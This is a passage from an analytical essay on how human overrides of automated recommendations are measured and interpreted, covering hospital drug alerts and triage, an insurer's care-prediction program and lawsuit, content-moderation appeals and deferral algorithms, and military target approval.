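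High override rates can overstate how often doctors reject a warning's advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) studied a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where doctors received 7,098 warnings about drug interactions in 2020 and overrode 6,551 of them, or 92%. In 60% of the overrides, the doctor's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended". These doctors kept the drug but said they would follow the warning's advice on how to use it, which is closer to partial acceptance than to a veto. In another 26%, the patient had already tolerated the combination.

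The doctors may have picked whichever reason got them past the warning fastest, and they gave no reason for 13% of the overrides. The study didn't examine what happened to the patients.

Alanazi and colleagues also cite research on hospital inpatients in which about 60% of overrides were appropriate. The share ranged from 98% for warnings about duplicate drugs to 2.2% for warnings about poor kidney function. A program that used only the average would give far too much weight to overrides of kidney warnings and too little to overrides of duplicate-drug warnings.

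### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is *alert fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that didn't matter. Ancker and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Clinicians may suffer from *cognitive overload*, with too many alerts and too little time to work out which are important. Or they may become *desensitized*, responding less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. A hospital could reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, but to counter desensitization it might need to change how familiar alerts look.

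To test these explanations, Ancker and colleagues used records from 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of community health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as flu vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders, but they accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

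Clinicians who received more reminders per visit were less likely to accept them, and each additional reminder was associated with a 30% fall in the chance of accepting any one of them. About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and each 5-percentage-point rise in this share was associated with a further 10% fall in acceptance. But clinicians who saw more patients didn't accept fewer alerts, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time.

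This supports the explanation that the alerts themselves overload clinicians, over explanations based on general busyness or desensitization, at least for these reminders. Other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to clinical-trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and a review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Their own study compared different clinicians, so it can't show that a clinician who was sent fewer reminders would accept a larger share of them.

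If the relationship is causal, though, adding even a sound alert can do harm. Suppose a doctor sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, to 14%, the doctor accepts only 0.56 per visit. Designers therefore have a good reason to count interruptions as a drawback.

Repeated alerts also distort what a program can learn from overrides. A doctor who decides that a patient can safely take two drugs together may have to dismiss the same warning at every renewal. Suppose the program starts with a 10% probability that the warning is wrong, and the doctor is as reliable as the careful reviewer in earlier examples. One dismissal should raise that probability to 64%. A program that treats three dismissals of the same warning as independent will raise it to 99.8%, although the doctor made only one judgement.

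### Hiding the alerts that doctors dismiss

One response to alert fatigue is to predict which alerts a doctor will dismiss and stop showing them. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) tried this with data from a teaching hospital in Taiwan, where a program checks prescriptions against patients' diagnoses. Between August 2018 and May 2019, about 3% of prescriptions set off an alert. Removing duplicates left 6,453 prescriptions, each labeled by whether the physician accepted or rejected the alert.

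They trained five kinds of model on information such as the drug, the diagnosis, the hospital department and the identity of the physician. The best, a neural network, had an AUROC of 0.94. This means that if someone picked one accepted and one rejected alert at random, the network would rank them correctly 94% of the time. Its overall accuracy was about 85%. (One of the paper's tables gives 88.5%, but the lower figure fits the other results better.)

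Poly and colleagues suggest interrupting a physician only if the model predicts that the physician will accept the alert. Otherwise the program would show nothing, or a notice that doesn't interrupt. A weekly e-mail would list all of each physician's alerts, including the hidden ones. The researchers tested only the predictions and didn't hide any alerts from physicians.

Even if the plan is judged only on how well it predicts dismissals, it has a drawback. The network recognized 87% of the alerts that physicians accepted, so the program would hide the other 13%, which physicians would have acted on. That would be a serious loss at this hospital, where physicians accepted many alerts, including 53% of those in neurology, the department with the most.

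A bigger problem is that the label records only that a physician dismissed the alert, which doesn't mean the alert was clinically irrelevant. In the inpatient research that Alanazi and colleagues cite, almost every override of a kidney warning was inappropriate. A model trained on such overrides could predict them perfectly and hide the warnings that doctors most needed to heed. Because the Taiwanese model uses the prescriber's identity, it could also learn that a particular physician dismisses nearly everything. It would then hide the most warnings from the physician who may be ignoring the most valid ones. This is suppression bias, and once the program hides an alert, nobody can accept it and show that the prediction was wrong. The weekly e-mail might expose some mistakes, but by then a patient could have been taking the drug for days.

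Predicted acceptance alone is also not enough to decide whether to show an alert. Under the rule Horvitz used for LookOut, an alert with a 2% chance of acceptance is still worth showing if accepting it does more than 49 times as much good as dismissing it does harm. A warning about a fatal drug interaction could easily meet that threshold, even after allowing for its effect on the doctor's attention to other alerts, but a reminder to fill in a form probably wouldn't. A program that hides every alert with less than a 50% chance of acceptance would hide both.

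A hospital could get better labels by asking pharmacists to judge a sample of alerts without knowing how the physician responded. It could also improve the alerts instead of hiding them. Alruwaili and colleagues describe a study of several American hospitals in which kidney warnings tailored to the patient's circumstances led to fewer inappropriate overrides than standard warnings did.

### Overrides as fault reports

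Doctors sometimes explain what is wrong with an alert as they dismiss it. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that recommended insulin for emergency patients. Doctors often overrode it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin". Researchers investigated and found that the alert's logic missed some of the insulin that patients had already received. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, a program that picked out important comments helped identify faults in 26% of alert rules.

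A model that predicts dismissals would have learned to hide the insulin alert, even from doctors whose patients needed insulin. The comments gave the hospital enough information to fix the alert.

The comments also help to distinguish the causes of overrides that Singh and colleagues describe. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, doctors who dismissed a flu vaccination reminder wrote "patient declined", "out of season" or "defer to primary team". A patient's refusal isn't evidence of a fault in the reminder. But a reminder that appears out of season needs different dates, and one that reaches a doctor who isn't in charge of the patient's general care should go to a different doctor.

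Vanderbilt's clinicians wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a year, an average of 239 per alert, so reading them all is difficult. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4, an early large language model, summarize 3,919 comments on eight alerts, and asked two physicians to do the same. Without knowing who had written which summaries, five experts rated GPT-4's as more complete than the physicians' (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7) and about as clear, accurate and useful. Current models would probably do better. But the study did not test whether anyone used the summaries to improve an alert, and the clinicians who write comments may not be typical.

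Override rates can identify alerts worth investigating even without comments. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals between January and June 2023, excluding drug-interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven of the alerts studied accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these eleven about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

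The researchers asked a panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff why each of the most overridden alerts was needed and why people overrode it.

| Alert | Override rate | The panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has verified the patient's home medications | 99% | It appears if a physician opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it |
| The patient may have suicidal thoughts | 98% | It responds to a diagnosis such as depression in the patient's history instead of the reason for admission, and offers the nurse nothing to click |
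| The emergency department isn't on the treatment team | 97% | It appears by accident when an outpatient clinician opens the record |
| The patient needs a discharge planning assessment | 86% | A regulatory standard requires it |

Nurses may dismiss an alert for any of these reasons even when its subject is important. They dismissed the alert about suicidal thoughts 138,720 times in six months, but it would be dangerous to conclude that suicide risk doesn't matter, or even that nurses think so. The hospital needed to change what set off the alert and let nurses order an assessment from it. The discharge alert may have to stay even if nurses never find it helpful.

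A sudden change in the override rate can also come from outside the software. In April 2023, overrides of an alert about infection control rose sharply. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. But the hospitals had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, so the alert was operating under different rules. A program that learned from the override figures alone could have wrongly classified the rise as a decline in the alert's quality.

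Investigating alerts manually takes a lot of work. A ten-step manual review at Vanderbilt reduced unnecessary alerts by 15%. Predicting which alerts clinicians will dismiss takes much less work, so hospitals may be tempted to do that instead. A sensible compromise would be to use the predictions to decide which alerts people should investigate first.

### Triage at three hospitals

The emergency triage program that Levin and colleagues describe gives advice on every patient, so nurses don't have to wonder why it has interrupted them. It estimates the patient's risks with a model trained separately for each hospital, then compares them with set cutoffs to recommend an urgency level. The nurse makes the final decision. To explain its recommendation, the program calculates how much each piece of information, such as a fast heart rate, contributed to the prediction.

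The cutoffs between levels make a nurse's veto harder to interpret. Suppose the program estimates a 4% risk of critical illness, and the cutoff for level 2 is 5%. A nurse who chooses level 2 may think the risk is really 10%, or may agree that it is 4% and think that is high enough. The nurse's entry is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether the program's prediction should be revised or the hospital should reconsider its cutoff.

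Andrew Taylor and colleagues published an evaluation of the program in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared the 180 days before and after its introduction at each of the three emergency departments, a total of 174,648 visits. The share of patients at level 3, who often wait longest, fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, while levels 4 and 5 grew. The median visit shortened by 19 minutes, and the researchers attributed about 16 of those minutes to the program after adjusting for other differences.

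The news report *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) says that nurses with the program became better at identifying patients who turned out to need critical care, even as they moved towards less urgent triage levels. Critically ill patients also reached that care over two hours sooner. The study didn't establish whether patients ended up healthier. Because it compared periods before and after the change, other causes, such as seasonal illness, could have contributed to the results.

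Taylor and colleagues also divided nurses by how often they agreed with the program. Nurses who agreed often generally did better than the program would have done alone, while those who agreed less did worse than the program on every measure. The researchers caution that the nurses who agreed often may simply have been better at triage and so known when to accept the advice.

This finding is more informative about vetoes than an agreement rate is. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the program, so if the comparison covers the same patients, any difference between a nurse and the program must come from the cases where they disagreed. The high-agreement nurses' overrides therefore improved triage on balance, and the low-agreement nurses' overrides made it worse. Rewarding agreement might stop some of the second group's harmful overrides, but it would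 also discourage the first group's useful ones.

Nurses' judgement doesn't always add to a program's. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarized by the medical reference service epocrates, nurses predicted during triage whether patients would need admission. They were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.4% for a machine learning model, and combining their predictions with the model's didn't improve on the model alone. But these nurses made a prediction for each patient instead of choosing when to overrule a program. A nurse who is less accurate than a program on average can still improve the results by overruling it only when she notices something it missed.

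Hospitals also have a financial interest in what nurses decide. In the 180 days after adopting the triage program, the three departments treated 9.6% more patients and took in $15.4 million more in revenue. Levin and colleagues estimate that this raised the operating margin by between $0.9 million and $12.6 million, depending on how they calculated costs. A manager who credits the program with the gain may see a nurse's override as lost money. Nurses at these hospitals kept full authority over triage levels, but other organizations may not give their staff the same authority.

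### When a veto counts as a deviation

The clearest reported example of an organization treating overrides as deviations comes from American health insurance. Insurers that offer private plans under Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65, have to decide how long to pay for a patient's care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed a program, nH Predict, that predicts how many days of this care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others.

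Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026) that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the program predicted. According to Potter, who cites the news site STAT, staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor said.

A 1% target leaves almost no room for judgement. If it applied to each patient, a 20-day prediction would allow a difference of less than five hours. If it applied to an employee's average, someone with 50 such patients could add only 10 days in total before any extra time for one patient had to be taken from another.

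In the cost model of the veto, a program's score falls when a person refuses its recommendation. Here, if the reports are accurate, the company penalized the staff instead. They could still disagree with the prediction, but they risked their jobs by doing so, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the program was right. If the company also added the resulting stays to its database, the program's predictions would look accurate partly because staff had made them come true.

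Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that includes naviHealth, disputes this account. A spokesperson told the trade publication Becker's that nH Predict isn't used to make coverage decisions, but to guide what the company tells care providers and families about the help a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The company says the lawsuit over the program "has no merit".

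The lead plaintiff in that lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His family and others filed the complaint in November 2023. It alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned.

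The widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit, which bases it on these successful appeals. But the appeals don't show how often the denials were wrong overall. Suppose the company issued 100,000 denials. By the complaint's figures, patients appealed 200 and won 180. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800, so if a successful appeal means that the denial was wrong, the true error rate could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. The patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases. But sick and elderly people may not have the energy to challenge an insurer, so the lack of an appeal doesn't show that a denial was sound. High reversal rates aren't unique to this program. Potter reports that across all private Medicare plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals.

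The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that federal law ruled out several of the claims, but that the judge let the plaintiffs pursue breach of contract. The company's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The question is whether the company kept that promise when it used the program. A person's signature on a denial may not be enough to keep it if that person had no real freedom to decide otherwise.

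The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. These documents could show whether staff could depart from the prediction. The company doesn't have to disclose the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding doesn't establish whether the program caused the increase, because the company changed who managed the care at the same time.

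The court hasn't yet decided whether the program determined anyone's coverage. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) of May, it gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent other patients as a class, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1, the court let the company amend its answer to the complaint, extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable.

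### What an absence of vetoes proves

An organization may want to relax human supervision once people stop finding mistakes. For example, a clinic might let an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician would have to approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the physician would review decisions only after the AI had made them, and from then on would check a weekly sample.

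Suppose the physician approves all of the first 100 prescriptions. If the physician notices every bad one, this is fairly good evidence that fewer than 3% are bad, because at a rate of 3% the chance of seeing none in 100 would be only about 5%. If the physician catches 80% of bad prescriptions, approving all 100 is just as likely when 3.7% are bad. If the physician catches only 13.6%, like the testers who approved Claude Code's commands in Anthropic's experiment, it is just as likely when about 22% are bad.

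A lack of vetoes is therefore only as informative as the review is careful. The clinic could measure how carefully the physician reviews prescriptions by adding a few unsuitable ones to the queue and counting how many the physician rejects, provided that none can reach a patient.

Rare harms are also hard to detect in a small group of patients. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that makes a treatment dangerous, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients has it. Early patients may also differ from later ones, for example by having milder acne.

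Reviewing decisions afterwards protects patients less than approving them in advance, since a patient may already have started the treatment when the physician objects. But later review can produce better evidence. If a physician blocks a prescription, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. The clinic can compare a later objection with what happened to the patient, provided the patient used the treatment and someone followed up. The second stage could therefore show whether the physician's vetoes in the first were well founded.

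In the final stage, the chance of catching a fault depends on the size of the sample. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week, the physician checks 10 of them perfectly, and a new fault affects one patient in 100. Each week's sample has about a 10% chance of including an affected patient. Finding the fault would take about ten weeks on average, and by then the AI would have given about 20 people the wrong treatment.

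## Content moderation

A large social network makes far too many moderation decisions for people to check them all. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 figures of about 60 billion Facebook posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Software therefore makes most of the decisions to remove posts. It also picks many of the posts that people review, so it largely determines where a human veto is possible.

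### The path of a post

In December 2025, a photographer from Czechia challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. Both nipples were blurred, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the case, and Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) explains the process such a photo goes through.

First a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, gives the photo a score. Platforms commonly compare the score with two thresholds, say 20% and 95%. The software keeps a photo that scores below 20%, removes one above 95%, and sends anything in between to a reviewer. When Meta's software selects posts for review, it also factors in how severe the harm could be and how fast the post is spreading.

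If a photo scores 60%, a reviewer sees it and can keep it. If it scores 97%, the software removes it without human review, and the photographer has to appeal. In the EU in the first half of 2025, software made 94% of Facebook's removals for adult nudity and 81% of its removals of ordinary posts overall.

What Meta does with a person's disagreement depends on where it occurs:

| Step | How a person can disagree with the software | What Meta does with the disagreement |
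|---|---|---|
| Test before launch | Reviewers check what a new classifier would have done | Counts it as an error |
| Ordinary review | A reviewer keeps a post that the classifier flagged | Uses the decision as a training label |
| Random audit | An auditor rejects the software's decision | Counts it as an error |
| Appeal | The photographer wins and the photo returns | Counts it in the "overturn rate" |
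| Investigation after unusual appeal figures | Reviewers label a sample of the classifier's recent decisions | Checks its accuracy, and may withdraw it |
| Outside review | An independent body recommends restoring the photo | Decides whether to comply |

Meta says reviewers' labelling decisions train its software, so decisions on appeal may also be used as training data. But the company describes successful appeals mainly as a warning sign for engineers.

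A reviewer who removes a post also marks which rule it broke. Vetoing a recommended removal leaves a less detailed label, because there is no broken rule to mark. For example, the classifier may learn that a nude image was acceptable without learning that it was acceptable because it was blurred.

The overturn rate is the share of automated actions that Meta later reverses. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. Meta calls it only an approximate guide to accuracy, because "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". A platform that treated the rate as a target could lower it by rejecting more appeals or making it harder to appeal. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions falls short of EU law.

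### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* means training a program to choose which cases to pass to a person. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) gives a general formula and uses content moderation as an example. Let *d*(*x*) be 1 if the program passes case *x* to a person and 0 if it decides alone. The loss is then

(1 − *d*(*x*)) × *M*(*x*) + *d*(*x*) × *H*(*x*),

where *M*(*x*) is the loss from the machine's decision and *H*(*x*) the loss from the person's. Training looks for the classifier and the deferral rule that together give the lowest average loss.

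Suppose the software misjudges 10% of a certain kind of post, reviewers misjudge 4%, and the time spent on a review counts as much as a 3% chance of a mistake. The software should leave these posts to reviewers, because 10 is more than 4 + 3. If it misjudged only 6%, it should decide alone, even though reviewers would make fewer mistakes.

However, the program has to estimate its own error rate. If it estimates that it misjudges 2% of the posts in some dialect when it really misjudges 30%, it won't send those posts to anyone, so it won't receive the vetoes that could correct its estimate.

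Lykouris and Weng modeled this problem of selective labels along with a shortage of reviewers. Each post does an unknown amount of harm *c* in every period it stays up, and *c* is negative if the post is beneficial. The software receives only the post's type, such as whether it contains a certain word, while a reviewer sees *c* exactly. The software determines whether the post stays up for now, whether it enters the review queue, and which waiting post the reviewers see next.

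If nobody reviews a post, the software's expected loss per period is at least

*r* = min(E[max(*c*, 0)], E[max(−*c*, 0)]).

The first term is the expected harm from keeping posts of this type, and the second is the expected benefit lost by removing them. Multiplying *r* by the time a post stays in circulation gives the loss that a review could prevent.

For example, suppose an insult is equally likely to have a *c* of 1 or −1, depending on whether the people involved are friends. The average is 0 and *r* is 0.5. Now suppose a piece of health advice has a 20% chance of a *c* of 10 and an 80% chance of −5. The average is −2, so the software should keep it, but *r* is 2. A rule that selects posts with an average near zero would select the insult for review, although reviewing the health advice prevents four times as much loss.

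Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sends a post for review if the loss that a review could prevent, suitably weighted, is greater than the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The same post might therefore get a review on a quiet morning but not on a busy evening.

They measure the algorithm's *regret*, its extra loss per period compared with an idealized benchmark with the same limited number of reviewers. Let ℓ be the longest time a post circulates and *K* the number of types. If a platform relies only on software or only on people, regret grows at least in proportion to ℓ. With their algorithm, it grows no faster than √(*K*ℓ), so if posts circulate 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on regret rises only tenfold. They also prove that no deterministic rule can make regret grow more slowly than √ℓ.

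Those results assume that the typical harm of each type of post is known in advance. If the software has to learn it, a common approach is to use an optimistic estimate of what reviewing an unfamiliar type could save. Lykouris and Weng show that this is inefficient because, like LookOut's rule, it ignores the value of the reviewer's answer for later cases. Their learning version also gives priority to posts whose labels would help settle whether to keep or remove a whole type, with at most one such post waiting at a time. The extra regret from having to learn then shrinks towards zero over time.

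Their model assumes that reviewers are always right, so every veto is a perfect label, which isn't true of real reviewers.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* addresses a related problem in which the language model always answers the same way and only the deferral rule is updated. A veto can therefore change who decides the next similar case, but not how the model would have decided it. The paper also notes that Lykouris and Weng's benchmark assumes every post that joins the queue is reviewed immediately.

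The shortage of reviewers is a serious limit in practice. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that removing every tweet an AI flagged as hateful would either take down a lot of acceptable content or miss much of the hate. The AI was better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2% of its scores, though reviewers who looked only at those would miss the rest. In a simulation, platforms had too few staff to reduce people's exposure to hate substantially. Employing enough AI-guided reviewers to prevent most engagement with hate would cost less than the maximum regulatory fines.

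Appeals are valuable partly because users choose them, so they can bring up mistakes that the software was too confident to send to anyone.

### YouTube in 2020

YouTube's software normally flags videos for people to check. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, and their decisions also train the software. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, the company chose to let the software remove more videos without review rather than remove fewer.

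In the second quarter of 2020, YouTube removed more than twice as many videos as in the first. Removals for suspected violent extremism or danger to children more than tripled. Appeals doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. MyJoyOnline, citing the Financial Times, reports totals of about 11 million removals and 320,000 appeals.

About 160,000 videos were therefore restored, or 1.5% of those removed. As with the insurance denials, the appeals reveal little about the cases that nobody challenged. But between quarters, removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so people appealed about the same share of removals as before. The share of appeals that succeeded also doubled, which suggests that removals had probably become less accurate.

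The figures don't isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because YouTube made other changes at the same time. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas, assigned extra staff to appeals, and stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for most removals that nobody had reviewed. The change to strikes may have affected who appealed.

YouTube later brought human moderators back. While they were away, it lost many of its usual training labels and vetoes. Successful appeals could replace only some of those labels, and only for videos whose owners objected.

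### Reversals in the EU's reports

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets users challenge moderation decisions and requires platforms to report the results. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. Maynard, a blogger who tallied the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, found a reversal rate of 39.1% (17.7 million of 45.3 million decided complaints). The two figures may cover different services, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that platforms are making more mistakes. Google Search, for example, reported 17.8 million complaints without giving their outcomes.

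An overall rate also hides large differences between rules. These are Facebook's figures for the EU in the first half of 2025:

| Reason for removal | Share removed by software | Posts restored per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27 |
| Adult nudity | 94% | 55 |
| Restricted goods | 71% | 39 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |

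Some of the restored posts come from earlier appeals, so the last column is approximate. Appeals succeeded more often under the rules that software mostly enforces, possibly because an appeal against an automated removal may be the first time a person looks at the post, and obvious mistakes have not yet been caught. When a post is removed for bullying, a person has usually already reviewed it before the appeal. But the rules also differ, and it may be easier to recognize a wrongly removed nude than to decide whether a joke is hateful.

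A low reversal rate doesn't show that the original decisions were right, because the platform is judging itself. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, reviews decisions by several platforms against each platform's own policies. It overturned 35 of the 77 hate speech removals it examined, or 45%. Its cases are a small and unusual selection, since users have to make the effort to submit them.

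Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre overturned 59% of the 2,907 decisions for which it could see the content. It found against platforms in 52% of disputes about removed posts and 63% of disputes about posts left up. In another 7,378 disputes, it ruled for the user by default because it hadn't received the content from the platform. Counting these default rulings would raise the reversal rate to 88%, but they measure how well platforms cooperate rather than whether the original decisions were right.

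Disputes about posts left up concern posts that may have been kept by mistake, an error that vetoes of removals can't reveal. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 1.94 million complaints from people who had reported a post and disagreed with the decision to keep it. About 10% of these complaints led to a removal, whereas about 35% of complaints about removals led to a restored post.

Platforms also report the accuracy of their software directly. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first reports to use a common EU template, covering the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 96% (the share of flagged posts that broke the rules) and a recall of 52% (the share of rule-breaking posts that the software flagged). YouTube reported an accuracy of 99% for users' videos but a recall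 of 0.15%. Both YouTube figures can be true because, if nearly all videos are acceptable, software that flagged nothing would still be right nearly all the time.

Trujillo and colleagues recommend caution with the moderation data that platforms submit to the EU's database. X, for example, recorded nearly all its decisions there as manual, although it had made them almost instantly. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) estimates human involvement from the delay before a decision. A label that appears within seconds is probably automatic, while one that takes hours or days suggests human review. Regulators could use the same check to find out whether anyone had time to consider a veto.

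### Replacing moderators with AI

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). It reported 3,738 moderators for the region, 64 more than half a year earlier but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it had in October 2024. The company announced plans to cut 150 trust and safety jobs in Berlin in July 2025, according to Eurofound (2025). In July 2026 it announced another 300 job cuts in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

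Meta is making a similar change. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would rely less on moderators employed by outside firms. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta said it would deploy its new AI systems once they "consistently perform better than our current methods". People will still play a large part in higher-level decisions, such as account appeals and reports to the police, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. By June, one news headline listed in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) said AI was replacing half of Meta's human reviews.

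AI may well be more accurate than hurried reviewers. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with helping reduce the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026. About 91% of the platform's enforcement actions were correct at the end of that period.

But these measurements need a standard of correctness, and that has usually been people's labels. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the samples. The company now plans to use AI to help measure prevalence as well. If the AI that measures violations makes the same mistakes as the AI that removes them, the figures will look good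 even though the mistakes remain. Meta would therefore still need the kind of independent random checks described earlier for hospitals, even after people stop doing most routine reviews.

### Misread posts, disputed rules and local norms

A moderator applies a written policy, usually the company's own, whereas a doctor who vetoes a drug judges what will help a patient. According to the European Commission, 99% of the moderation decisions reported under the DSA in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms and conditions. A moderator's veto may therefore show that the software misclassified the post, that the rule is unclear, or that the post means something different where its author lives.

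If the classifier overlooked the blurring in the photographer's case, it misread the image, and more examples of blurred nudes could correct it. If two moderators both notice the blurring but disagree about whether the rule permits it, the company needs to clarify the rule. If a word is an insult in one country but a friendly greeting in another, the platform needs someone who knows how people use it locally. A label that records only "keep" or "remove" doesn't distinguish between these problems.

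Meta's overturn rates vary between languages, from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. The software may be worse at reading some languages or misunderstand local usage. But people in some countries may also be more likely to appeal, so the rates alone can't show which languages need better software.

Labels can also become outdated when a company changes its policy. In March 2026, Meta said it would start handling "violence-inducing conspiracy networks" under its policy on violence and incitement. It also said it would remove QAnon and Antifa content when it appeared with signs of a threat. A moderator's earlier decision about such a post may be a misleading label for the new rule, even if it was correct under the old one.

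When moderators disagree, platforms can train a classifier on the majority's decision or keep the disagreement in the training data. Training only on the majority's decision can eliminate the human veto in these cases. Suppose ten moderators judge posts that contain the ambiguous greeting, and each time six vote to remove the post and four to keep it. If the platform stores only the majority's decision, it labels every such post "remove". The classifier learns to score these posts near 100%, above the 95% threshold, so the software removes them without review. If the platform instead stores the 60% vote, the classifier learns to score them near 60%, and the software sends them to a person.

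Keeping the disagreement has drawbacks. The platform has to pay several moderators to judge the same post, and it sends more borderline posts to a queue that may already be too long. Some of the four dissenting votes might be careless mistakes. Each post still needs a single decision, and users can reasonably expect the platform to treat identical posts alike.

The time a moderator takes could be an easier way to identify difficult cases. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) asked 1,854 American adults to compare pairs of posts and choose the one more likely to break a policy like X's. The researchers recorded how long people took and how much text six AI reasoning models generated for the same choices, and found that people and models responded similarly to difficulty. A platform could ask for a second opinion when a moderator or a model takes unusually long. But quick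 decisions can also be wrong, because a moderator who doesn't know the local meaning of a greeting may remove it without hesitation.

Majority labels make sense when disagreements come from misreadings, since careless mistakes tend to cancel out. They work badly when the minority knows more, as the experts did in the heart failure example. If the four moderators who voted to keep the greeting are the only ones who speak the dialect, the platform should follow them, and a 60% score is only a little better than a 100% one. To identify such cases, the platform has to record which moderators disagreed, what languages they know and which part of the policy they disagreed about.

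## Military targeting

A missile strike cannot be undone the way a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, so armed forces that let software find or recommend targets rely heavily on a person's chance to reject a target before the strike.

### Approval and action unless stopped

The American Patriot air defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley (2017) describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on Patriot and similar systems.

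If the operator does nothing, a system that needs approval to fire may let an attacker through, while a system in automatic mode may hit something it shouldn't. Automatic mode makes sense when nearly everything the radar picks out is hostile and there are only seconds to respond.

Time pressure can turn a system that requires human approval into one that proceeds unless a human objects, even if nobody changes a setting. Suppose an officer has to approve or refuse 30 recommended targets an hour, and checking one properly takes ten minutes. The officer can check only six. If a refusal requires a written reason and an approval requires only a click, the officer will probably approve the other 24 unless they happen to notice something about one of them.

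If 10% of the targets are wrong and the officer catches 80% of the wrong ones that are properly checked, about 84% of the wrong targets still go ahead, each logged as approved by a person.

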